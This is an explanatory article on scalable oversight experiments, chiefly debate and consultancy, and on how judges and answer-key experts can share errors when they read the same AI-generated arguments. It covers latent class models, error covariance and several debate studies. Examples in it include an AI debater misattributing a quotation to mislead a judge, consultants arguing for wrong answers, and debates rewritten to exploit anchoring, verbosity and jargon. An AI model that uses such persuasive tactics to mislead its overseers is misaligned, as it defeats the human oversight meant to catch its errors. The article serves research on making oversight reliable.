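# Shared errors when experts and overseers read the same AI-generated arguments

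## How oversight experiments are run and scored

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or AI systems they trust, can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which one or two AI systems argue about the answer to a question that an overseer cannot answer alone. The overseer picks an answer, and the experimenters compare it with a list of answers they treat as correct.

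The overseer in an oversight experiment is called the *judge* and may be a person or a language model. The recorded arguments on one question are the *transcript*. The list of correct answers, the *answer key*, is written by *key-writing experts*, who may be specialists or just people with better information than the judge. The judge's *apparent accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge agrees with the key. It equals true accuracy when the key has no errors, but keys do have errors. If the same misleading AI argument reaches both the judge and the experts, they may settle on the same wrong answer, and the judge's answer is then scored as correct.

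### Sandwiching

Researchers can't score a judge's verdict on a question that nobody can answer. Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022, instead tests oversight on questions that some people can answer. The experimenters choose a task that the AI does better than one group of people but worse than another. The weaker group works with the AI and tries to match the stronger group's answers, which are used as the standard. If an oversight procedure succeeds in this test, there is some reason to hope that it will still succeed when no stronger group exists.

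Experiments often omit the stronger group. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues replaced it with fixed labels from existing datasets, as Bowman's team had done. They also replaced the weaker people with weaker language models, which made the experiments cheaper and faster.

The judge must be at some disadvantage to the AI, and the simplest way to create one is to withhold a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. The debaters could read the whole story, about 28,000 characters on average, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. General knowledge helped little because the stories are fiction, so in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability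 between 45% and 55%. Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a less capable model. This gap in ability is closer to the one that matters in the long run, since a future system's advantage is unlikely to be only that it has read something its overseer has not.

### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems compete to convince a judge of opposing answers. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a debater would do best by telling the truth. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the system. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training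 on human approval, where a model rewarded for convincing people may learn to do so even when it is wrong.

One debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) shows how arguments are scored. The question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator turn out to be visitors from other worlds, and each explains his business on Earth. Paul is looking for meat for a company whose customers eat humans, while the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The answer key therefore lists A, that Paul is seeking a source of protein, as correct. Answer B is that Paul is scouting for tourists, which is actually the narrator's job.

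Two AI debaters argued for three rounds. The debater for A quoted Paul's line about the meat business. The debater for B quoted the narrator's line about tourists and attributed it to Paul. Both quotations passed an automatic check, which marks a quotation as verified if the same words occur in the story, regardless of who says them. The debater for A pointed out the false attribution but repeated the same line in every round instead of quoting the surrounding dialogue, which would have settled the dispute.

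The human judge noted that no verified evidence showed who was speaking, leaned towards B, and gave it 55%, the lowest confidence the interface allowed for a chosen answer. The answer key lists A, so the accuracy figure counts the verdict as wrong, just as it would have counted a verdict of B at 95%.

Some experiments also score confidence. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the answer marked correct in the answer key, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. A judge who put 45% on that answer would score about −1.15 before deductions, slightly worse than the −1 for putting 50% on it.

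The people who wrote the answer key for the Tangier question had read the story, so the false attribution could not mislead them. A specialist who read only the transcript might have made the same mistake as the judge.

### Where the keys came from and who read the transcripts

The experiments before 2025 used debaters that are now several generations old, and their results are mainly of historical interest. In Michael and colleagues' study, where people argued both sides, judges agreed with the answer key in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 88% with AI debaters and 78% with AI consultants, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy on all nine of their tasks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already held opinions on the claims,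 asking people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about the disease. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

The facts about these studies that matter for shared errors are in their methods sections. A rater is *exposed* if they have read the AI's arguments before answering, and *blind* if they have not.

| Experiment | Source of the key | Key writers | Judges per transcript |
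|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | QuALITY question writers and annotators, who read the stories | Blind: the key came first | One, who also took part in the exchange |
| Khan and colleagues | The same dataset | Blind: the key came first | One human judge; several judge models read identical transcripts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Labels of existing datasets | Blind: the keys came first | One judge model per consultancy, since the judge asks questions; the debate format lets several models read one transcript |
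| Rahman and colleagues | Expert labels in the Check-COVID dataset | Blind: the key came first | One human judge, who took part in the exchange |

In all four experiments, the answer keys existed before the debates, so the AI's arguments cannot have caused any errors in them.

For QuALITY, crowdworkers read a whole document and wrote questions with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers then answered with unlimited time, and a separate group answered after 45 seconds with the text. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every untimed annotator chose the answer in QuALITY's key and called the question answerable and unambiguous, and fewer than half of the 45-second annotators chose that answer. The experts behind this key are therefore ordinary readers whose expertise is having read the story. The data that Michael and colleagues used had three or five untimed annotators per question.

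Judges can still share errors with a blind answer key. Michael and colleagues told judges to identify the answer the question writer had marked as correct, and showed them that answer after each debate. The researchers acknowledge that this makes guessing the writer's intentions and possible mistakes part of the judges' task. A judge who learns to do this could agree with the key even where it is wrong, without being influenced by a debater. Khan and colleagues stopped giving such feedback after training.

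The number of readers per transcript also differed within Khan and colleagues' study. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Each question received four to eight verdicts under each protocol, but the software generated a new transcript every time, so a bad argument in one transcript could mislead only one person. The judge models, however, all read identical transcripts on a separate set of 400 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo also judged the transcripts that the human judges had seen. When judges read the same transcript, their verdicts can share errors that come from the text.

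Check-COVID's experts created the answer key for the COVID-19 claims by comparing each claim with journal articles. Rahman and colleagues then used the language model GPT-4o to screen the claims for difficulty and realism before choosing 121 by hand. GPT-4o also played the debaters and consultants. It influenced which claims the judges saw but not which answers counted as correct. In each of three rounds, the judges wrote comments or questions and the AI systems replied, so each of the 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions produced its own transcript.

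Some more recent experiments don't rely on answer keys written by experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems, scored with test cases, and visual puzzles with one correct output. In its version of debate, a critic chooses whether to agree with a proposed answer. This method beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. Test cases are an imperfect check, since a faulty solution can pass an incomplete set. The larger limitation is that fields such as experimental design have no such automatic check, and developers there still depend heavily on expert labels or ratings by other models.

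### Sensitivity, specificity and the imperfect reference standard

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors come from accepting wrong consultants or rejecting correct ones. Two measures from medical testing separate these errors. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. In consultancy, a correct consultant takes the place of the disease, so sensitivity is the share of correct consultants the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong consultants the judge rejects.

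The consultancy sessions of Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. They report final accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, and for judges who had begun by agreeing or disagreeing with them. Adding up these groups, judges sided with a right consultant in 183 of 218 sessions and rejected a wrong one in only 86 of 230. That is a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 37%. Together they make the reported 60.0%, because overall accuracy is an average of the two:

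$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)\, Sp,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sessions with a right consultant, $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. These judges mostly believed whoever was advising them. Had right consultants been more common, their accuracy would have looked much better without any improvement in their judgement.

Elasky and colleagues avoid plain accuracy for a similar reason, because a judge that defaults to one verdict can score well on it. In the three pairings where their critic helped, most of the gain was in specificity, the share of wrong answers that judges rejected. Judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, but rejected correct answers about as often.

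Measures of sensitivity and specificity are only as accurate as the standard used to calculate them. Doctors evaluate a new test against an existing one, the *reference standard*, such as a biopsy or a laboratory culture. If the reference standard misses a case that the new test catches, the evaluation records a false alarm. Statisticians call this the problem of an imperfect reference standard, and an answer key is one such standard.

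Michael and colleagues tried to measure how imperfect their answer key was. After each debate, they asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the key's answer was correct. The debaters rated it as fully arguable 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. Counting each arguable case as half right, the researchers estimated that judges could reach about 92.5% accuracy at best. The ratings were not blind, since the debaters had just argued about the question for several rounds, but they suggest that the key was imperfect even after strict filtering. The researchers also traced 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates to questions with a false premise or a plainly wrong listed answer.

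### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Agreement among raters can be evidence of accuracy. Khan and colleagues reduced their pool of human judges from 30 to 21 without using the answer key, by removing those who agreed least with the other judges and those who wrote poor explanations. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

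A *latent class model* turns this idea into a numerical estimate. It treats the true answer as unobserved and works out each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Suppose three raters each call a set of claims true (1) or false (0). The two latent classes are the claims that really are true, a share $\pi$ of the total, and the claims that really are false. Rater $j$ has sensitivity $Se_j$ and specificity $Sp_j$. The probability that the three raters give the answers $y_1, y_2, y_3$ to a claim is

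$$P(y_1,y_2,y_3) = \pi \prod_{j=1}^{3} Se_j^{\,y_j}(1-Se_j)^{1-y_j} \;+\; (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{3} (1-Sp_j)^{\,y_j}Sp_j^{\,1-y_j}.$$

The left-hand product covers the possibility that the claim is true, and the right-hand product the possibility that it is false. With three raters there are eight possible patterns of answers. If $n_y$ claims show pattern $y$, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

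$$L = \prod_{y} P(y)^{\,n_y},$$

and the estimates are the values of $\pi$, $Se_j$ and $Sp_j$ that make $L$ as large as possible.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together is valid only if their answers are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's. The raters may still agree most of the time, but only because each responds to the truth. Their mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance.

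A simplified case shows how accuracy comes out of agreement. Let each rater be right equally often on true and false claims, with accuracy $a_j$. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $A_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. Rearranging gives

$$2A_{12}-1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1),$$

and the same holds for the other two pairs. Three equations in three unknowns have the solution

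$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

These formulas give each rater's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side of the formula for rater 1 is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The matching formulas give 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

The full model works in a similar way. Under conditional independence, the covariance between two raters' answers is $\pi(1-\pi)J_iJ_j$, where $J = Se + Sp - 1$. The three covariances determine the relative sizes of the $J$s, the three-way pattern of answers determines $\pi$, and each rater's overall rate of "true" answers then separates sensitivity from specificity. The eight pattern frequencies sum to one, so they supply seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns. The quantities are therefore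 *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine them. However, swapping the labels "true" and "false" gives a mirror-image solution that fits equally well, which analysts rule out by assuming that the raters do better than chance.

A judge and an answer key are only two raters, too few to determine how accurate each one is from how often they agree. In the simplified case, 84% agreement fits a judge who is right 84% of the time with a perfect key, but it fits equally well a judge who is right 90% of the time with a key that is right 92.5% of the time. A third rater removes that ambiguity only if the independence assumption holds.

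Suppose raters 1 and 2 in the three-rater example now read the same transcripts, some of which mislead them both. They agree on 80% of claims instead of 74%, though each is right as often as before. Without extra terms for this dependence, the calculation now estimates rater 1's accuracy at about 95% and rater 2's at about 84%. The estimate for rater 3, who read none of the transcripts, falls from 70% to about 68%.

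## How a shared argument makes errors dependent

In the three-rater example, rater 1 is right on 90% of claims and rater 2 on 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of claims and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they would agree on 74%. Reading the same transcripts raised their agreement to 80%. Neither rater's accuracy changed, so the six extra points split equally between shared correct answers and shared errors, and both are now right on 75% of claims and both wrong on 5%.

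The *error covariance*, written $c$, is the size of this excess:

$$c = P(\text{both right}) - P(\text{first right})\,P(\text{second right}).$$

Here $c$ is 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03, and the joint errors give the same value, 0.05 − 0.02. For two raters this accurate, $c$ is at most 0.08, which it would reach if rater 2 were wrong every time rater 1 was. The covariance of 0.03 makes joint errors two and a half times as common as they would be if the raters' errors were independent.

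Raters show *conditional dependence* if $c$ differs from zero among questions with the same true answer. Pooling true and false claims can be misleading. Suppose two raters each accept 90% of true claims but reject only 60% of false ones, and half the claims are true. Each is right 75% of the time. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are right on 58.5% of all claims, rather than the 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75) expected if their errors were independent overall. The difference of 0.0225 is entirely due to both raters' tendency to say "true".

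The solution is to calculate $c$ separately for true and false claims. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, do this for medical tests by adding a covariance to the product of two sensitivities. For raters, the equation is

$$P(\text{both accept} \mid \text{claim true}) = Se_1\,Se_2 + c_{\text{true}},$$

and false claims have a matching equation with specificities and a covariance of their own. Lewis and Torgerson think independence is hard to justify unless the tests rest on different biology, such as inspecting tissue by eye and detecting a pathogen's DNA. The raters in the running example are equally accurate on true and false claims, so a single $c$ is enough for them.

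### The transcript as a common cause

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows where the dependence comes from. Its five points are the true answer, the question's difficulty, the transcript, the judge's verdict and the expert's answer. The true answer and the difficulty both have arrows to the transcript, because an AI system argues differently for true and false answers and makes more mistakes on hard questions. All three have arrows to both the judge's verdict and the expert's answer. The arrows from the true answer to the verdict and the expert's answer stand for whatever a rater can learn without the AI, such as a measurement or specialist knowledge. No arrow connects the verdict and the expert's answer.

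Things that don't affect each other are independent once all their common causes are held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, apply this principle to show that people's opinions are independent given the truth if the truth is their only common cause. In the graph above, difficulty and the transcript are also common causes, so holding only the true answer fixed doesn't guarantee independence. Keeping the expert blind removes the arrow from the transcript to the expert's answer but leaves the arrows from difficulty.

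Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied a purer case, in which the truth reaches jurors only through evidence they all hear. For example, the wind might carry an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, where it could mislead the entire jury. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty, and sees ten jurors vote to acquit, will conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were conditionally independent given the truth, the observer would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

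Judges who have not read the QuALITY story are in nearly the same position as these jurors, because almost everything they know about the answer comes from the transcript. A specialist usually has other knowledge to draw on.

Researchers who combine verdicts from AI judges use similar graphs. In *CARE* (2026), an item's true quality and hidden confounders both affect the judges' scores, and the difficulty is identifying which hidden variable is the quality. As new judgements arrive, *JABER* (2026) keeps open the possibilities that the judges agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias.

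### From misleading transcripts to a covariance

Suppose a share $m$ of transcripts are misleading, in the sense that their readers are right less often than readers of the other, sound transcripts. Rater 1 is right with probability $s_1$ after a sound transcript and $s_1 - d_1$ after a misleading one, so $d_1$ is the rater's drop in accuracy. Rater 2 has $s_2$ and $d_2$. Within each kind of transcript, their errors are independent. Pooling the two kinds gives

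$$P(\text{both right}) = (1-m)\,s_1 s_2 + m\,(s_1-d_1)(s_2-d_2).$$

The raters' overall accuracies are $s_1 - m d_1$ and $s_2 - m d_2$. Subtracting the product of these from the line above cancels every term except those containing both drops, which leaves

$$c = m(1-m)\,d_1 d_2.$$

The running example fits this formula if 20% of transcripts are misleading, rater 1's accuracy falls from 97.5% to 60% after reading one, and rater 2's falls from 90% to 40%. Then $c$ = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.03. For 1,000 claims, the expected counts are:

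| Transcripts | Claims | Rater 1 right | Rater 2 right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 780 | 720 | 702 | 2 |
| Misleading | 200 | 120 | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 750 | 50 |

Within either of the first two rows, one rater's mistake does not help predict the other's. In the bottom row it does, because a mistake by rater 1 suggests that the transcript was misleading. Of the 50 joint errors, 48 come from the misleading transcripts.

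The formula multiplies the two drops in accuracy, so $c$ is zero if either rater's accuracy does not depend on the transcript. Keeping the expert blind to the transcript therefore removes this source of dependence, even if the judge is still easy to mislead. The factor $m(1-m)$ is largest when half the transcripts are misleading. Consultancy comes close to this by design, because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer.

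The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues suggests how large $c$ could be. Its judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, but in only 37% when the consultant was wrong. If two such judges had read the same transcripts and had nothing else in common, $c$ would have been about 0.05. Both would have been wrong on 21% of claims, compared with 16% if their errors had been independent.

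Real transcripts come in more than two kinds, and in general $c$ is the covariance between the two raters' chances of being right, taken across all the transcripts and questions in the experiment. Eckhardt and Lee obtained a result of this form for separately written computer programs, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write and check code. Ghanem points out that independence is a property of a pair and a set of tasks, so an expert might be independent of one judge but not of another. The covariance can even be negative, for example if slick arguments fool the judge but make the expert suspicious and more careful.

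There is some reason to expect both drops to be large for the same arguments. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Experts will catch some errors that judges miss, but if both groups share a weakness, this training could favour arguments that exploit it.

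### Other reasons for errors to coincide

A judge and an answer key can both be wrong even if they don't share a transcript. Medical researchers have long had to separate the possible causes, and *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) distinguishes three that people often confuse. *Incorporation bias* arises when the result of the test being evaluated becomes part of the reference standard. *Reference imperfection* means that the reference is sometimes wrong, whatever its relation to the test. *Correlated errors on a shared source* arise when the test and the reference draw on the same data and so fail on the same cases, even though neither influenced the other.

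Their review covers 44 studies of AI systems that look for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of these studies, the reference was a human reading of the same image that the AI received. The main problem was the images rather than incorporation bias, since the review found no study that described using the AI's output to make the human label. In human cadavers, a single digital radiograph revealed only 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed, and both the dentist and the AI will miss a lesion that does not appear on the image.

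Hiding the AI's output from the dentist prevents incorporation bias, but it does not make the lesion visible or correct a reference that is imperfect for other reasons. Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that the only remedy for errors on a shared image is a reference based on information the AI did not use, such as a three-dimensional scan.

A transcript that both the judge and the expert read is a shared source, like the radiograph. Hiding the judge's verdict from the expert would leave the errors from the transcript in place. Unlike a dentist, who needs some image of the tooth, an expert can often answer a question without reading an AI's argument about it. The experimenters added the transcript to the task, and they can withhold it.

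This classification assumes the experiment evaluates only the judge. If it evaluates the whole protocol, including the debaters, the transcript is part of what is being tested, and an expert who relies on it introduces something closer to incorporation bias. Withholding the transcript from the expert solves the problem in either case.

Shared transcripts are also easy to confuse with the following sources of error.

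If a clerk mislabels 5% of the answers in the key at random, those errors are unrelated to the judge's, so $c$ is zero. They still affect the judge's score. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending partly on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients.

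**Incorporation bias** appears in the causal graph as an arrow from the judge's verdict to the key. It would exist if the key were a majority vote that included the judge, or if experts revised their answers after seeing the verdict. Pavlou and colleagues describe a medical example in which a study tested scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The study checked the scans against the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans.

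**Difficulty.** Some questions are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, an ambiguous passage in a story may lead the annotators who write the answer key to the same wrong answer as the judge, even if the annotators have never seen a debate.

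Two people who already distrust vaccines may reject the same true claim about them even if they have read nothing in common. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the causes of systematic human error. AI judges trained on similar data can have an equivalent problem.

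The possible remedies differ:

| Source of error | Does it make $c$ differ from zero? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the key alone | No | More careful key writing |
| Incorporation bias | Yes | Hiding the judge's verdict from the experts |
| Difficulty | Yes | Better information, such as a direct measurement |
| Prior beliefs | Yes | Experts whose beliefs differ from the judge's |
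| Shared transcript | Yes | Withholding the transcript from the experts |

These sources can act together. A misleading argument may work because it appeals to a belief that the judge and the expert share, and hard questions probably produce more misleading arguments. So a positive $c$ alone does not show that the transcript is responsible. The clearest measure of the transcript's contribution is the change in $c$ when comparable experts answer the same questions with and without it.

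The keys in the four experiments described earlier were blind, so any dependence between the judges and the keys must come from something other than the transcripts, such as difficulty, prior beliefs or the feedback that Michael and colleagues gave their judges.

### Borderline cases

A sound argument can also make raters dependent. Suppose two raters are each right on 60% of questions without help, and on half of the questions both read a good argument that raises their accuracy to 90%. The formula gives $c$ = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0225, although no argument misled anyone. When one rater is right, the other is more likely to have read a helpful argument and be right too. If every transcript helped equally, $c$ would be zero. A positive covariance is therefore not evidence of harm, but it still violates the independence assumption of the latent class model, which cannot be used to determine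 whether the raters share good arguments or bad ones.

A harder case is an expert who reads a different transcript from the judge's, on the same question and by the same model. Whether this removes the dependence depends on why the model's transcripts mislead. Let $m_q$ be the chance that a new transcript on question $q$ is misleading. If the raters read separately generated transcripts, the covariance is

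$$c_{\text{separate}} = \operatorname{Var}(m_q)\,d_1 d_2,$$

where the variance is taken across questions. If every question has the same 20% chance, the variance is zero and separate transcripts remove all of the dependence in the running example. If the model misleads its readers on the same fifth of questions every time, separate transcripts remove none of it, and $c$ stays at 0.03. If half the questions have a 40% chance and the rest have none, $c$ falls to 0.0075.

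Repeated runs of the same model can fail together more often than chance would predict. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two AI agents running the same model in sequence both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The handoff between agents cannot fully explain this, because failures also coincided among agents that never saw each other's output. These agents were carrying out tasks, not writing arguments, so the figures may not carry over to debate. Still, they give little reason to treat a second transcript from the same model as independent evidence. UK AISI also warns that people may become overconfident when an AI provides many pieces of evidence that only appear independent.

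An expert might also read the transcript and then check the answer by experiment. This expert is exposed, but if the experiment settles the question, the expert's accuracy does not drop and $c$ is zero. If checking only reduces rater 2's drop from 50 percentage points to 5, $c$ falls from 0.03 to 0.003. So $c$ depends on how much the transcript changes the expert's chance of being right, which exposure alone does not determine.

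The transcript may still influence which experiment the expert chooses and when they stop looking for mistakes. Pavlou and colleagues describe this problem in radiology as *diagnostic review bias*, in which a reader who knows that one test was positive may search the reference images more carefully for disease. Similarly, an expert who tests only the points that two debaters disputed will miss a mistake that both accepted. Fixing the experimental procedure before the expert reads the transcript would offer better protection.

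### Adding judges

If judges make random mistakes, a majority vote among several of them is more accurate than a single verdict. This works much less well if they all read the same transcript. Consider judges with the accuracy of rater 2, who is right 90% of the time after a sound transcript and 40% after a misleading one. Suppose again that 20% of transcripts are misleading, with the same chance on every question. The accuracy of a majority vote is then:

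| Number of judges | Separate transcripts | One shared transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% |
| 11 | 99% | 85% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

When judges all read the same transcript, adding a few more helps by correcting careless mistakes. But a very large group almost always reaches the right answer when the transcript is sound and the wrong one when it is misleading, so its accuracy settles at 80%, no better than a single judge's.

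Dietrich and List proved a general result of this kind. If each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. If jurors are also equally good at interpreting all evidence, even a unanimous vote by ten million of them may leave reasonable doubt. Dietrich and Spiekermann found that the probability of a correct majority approaches a similar limit, the share of problems that are easy. They warned that larger groups can do worse even when most problems are easy, as in the fall from 86% to 80% in the table.

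Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of extra votes on a panel of AI judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5.

A UK AISI post on systematic human error explains what this means for debate. It treats an oversight protocol as a computation in which a person sometimes answers a question. If the person's errors are random, repeating the question enough times can overcome them. But if people are systematically wrong about a question, repeating it will produce the same wrong answer. The computation then has to use different questions, so that its conclusion does not depend on the one people get wrong.

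The post proposes a weaker assumption than error-free judgement, that people are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may replace the human answers on up to that share of questions. If both have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors. This test is stricter than a vote among more judges because a single systematic mistake can no longer decide the outcome.

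$\varepsilon$ depends on which questions people face. They might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could repeatedly steer them towards that 1%. In the discussion below the post, a reader asked how to check $\varepsilon$ experimentally without knowing the right answers. Someone suggested in reply that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide a partial check. But if those teams read the same AI arguments as the original judges, they could repeat the errors they are supposed to detect, which would make the estimate of $\varepsilon$ too low.

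## Evidence that readers of the same text err together

No published debate experiment appears to have measured the error covariance $c$ between judges and key-writing experts. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies in which several people read the same debate. Neither reports how often two readers of the same transcript were both wrong, but their results give some idea, and both teams have released data that could be used to calculate it.

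### Debates written to exploit biases

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an AI debater can gain votes through style alone. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each spoke three times, first presenting facts that suited its side, then arguing, then rebutting. The judges had not read the story and knew only what the debaters told them.

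The researchers then had one side's arguments and rebuttals rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgement, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The rewrites kept returning to facts from the opening (anchoring), added unnecessary detail (verbosity), used technical language (jargon) or relied on faulty reasoning such as false dilemmas. Half the rewrites helped the debater accusing the culprit and half helped the opponent, which separates the effect of style from the effect of being right. This produced 64 manipulated debates to compare with the four originals.

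Six AI models screened the manipulated debates. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, so the tactics had already worked on at least one AI judge before any person saw the debates.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulated debates had 297 judges, an average of between four and five per transcript, and the originals had 72, or 18 per transcript. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Of the 297 judges of manipulated debates, 174 (59%) sided with the manipulated debater. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

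Accuracy was just over 51% with or without manipulation, which is close to guessing. The tactics helped the true side as often as the false one, so they did not change overall accuracy.

More confident judges were not more accurate. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to have followed the manipulation. Noticing the manipulation may have helped a little, since the 30% who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people were generally poor at detecting manipulation. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported bias, compared with 49% of those who read an original debate.

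These results allow a rough estimate of the dependence that the tactics created. A shift of 8.6 points in either direction means that judges were right about 17 points more often when the tactic favoured the true side. Half of the transcripts favoured the false side, so the formula from the previous section gives

$$c = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.17 \times 0.17 \approx 0.007.$$

The confidence interval for the shift runs from about 0.001 to 0.02. The shift is small, but it is the part of the dependence that the text clearly caused, because the researchers varied the text and kept the case the same. Other differences between transcripts could add to it.

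Differences between the stories matter more than the tactics. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% for a story about a missing quarterback, 66% for one about a diamond necklace, 51% for a stolen trophy and 29% for a missing briefcase. Adjusted for sampling noise, these differences alone give a $c$ of about 0.025 between two people judging the same story, more than three times the contribution of the tactics.

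It is harder to say whether the debates caused this larger part. In the necklace story, the culprit's pointed heels left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 13 judges who reasoned mainly about who had the opportunity to steal the necklace, 11 were wrong, and many of them mentioned the pockets. The same misleading argument seems to have persuaded several of them, but the pockets can apparently mislead people without an AI's help. Liu and colleagues chose the colonel as the wrong answer because visitors to a mystery website, who had read the story but no debate, voted him guilty more often than any other innocent suspect.

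The study's finding about speaking order has the same problem. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, which the researchers interpret as an effect of the order. But that debater always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could simply mean that the first two stories were easier.

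The released responses should allow $c$ to be calculated within each transcript. The manipulated debates provide about 540 pairs of people who read the same text, enough for a standard error of roughly 0.011, which is small enough to detect a covariance of 0.03 but not one of 0.007. The estimate would not show what caused any covariance, because no participants judged the cases without a debate.

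The paper reports the six AI models' verdicts on every debate, so a similar calculation is already possible for them. Across the 64 manipulated debates, two models were both wrong 28% of the time, compared with about 22% if their errors had been independent. This overestimates shared error in debates generally, because the screening removed any transcript on which a model moved against the manipulation.

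### Beliefs before and after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what people believed before they read anything. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and for each question participants chose between a true statement and a false one. One question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

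Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

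The gain from debate may be partly luck. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started at 51%. If some people were guessing and guessed again, their accuracy would have moved back towards 50% whatever they read. The study had no group that answered twice without a debate in between, so it can't show how much of the gain came from repeated guessing.

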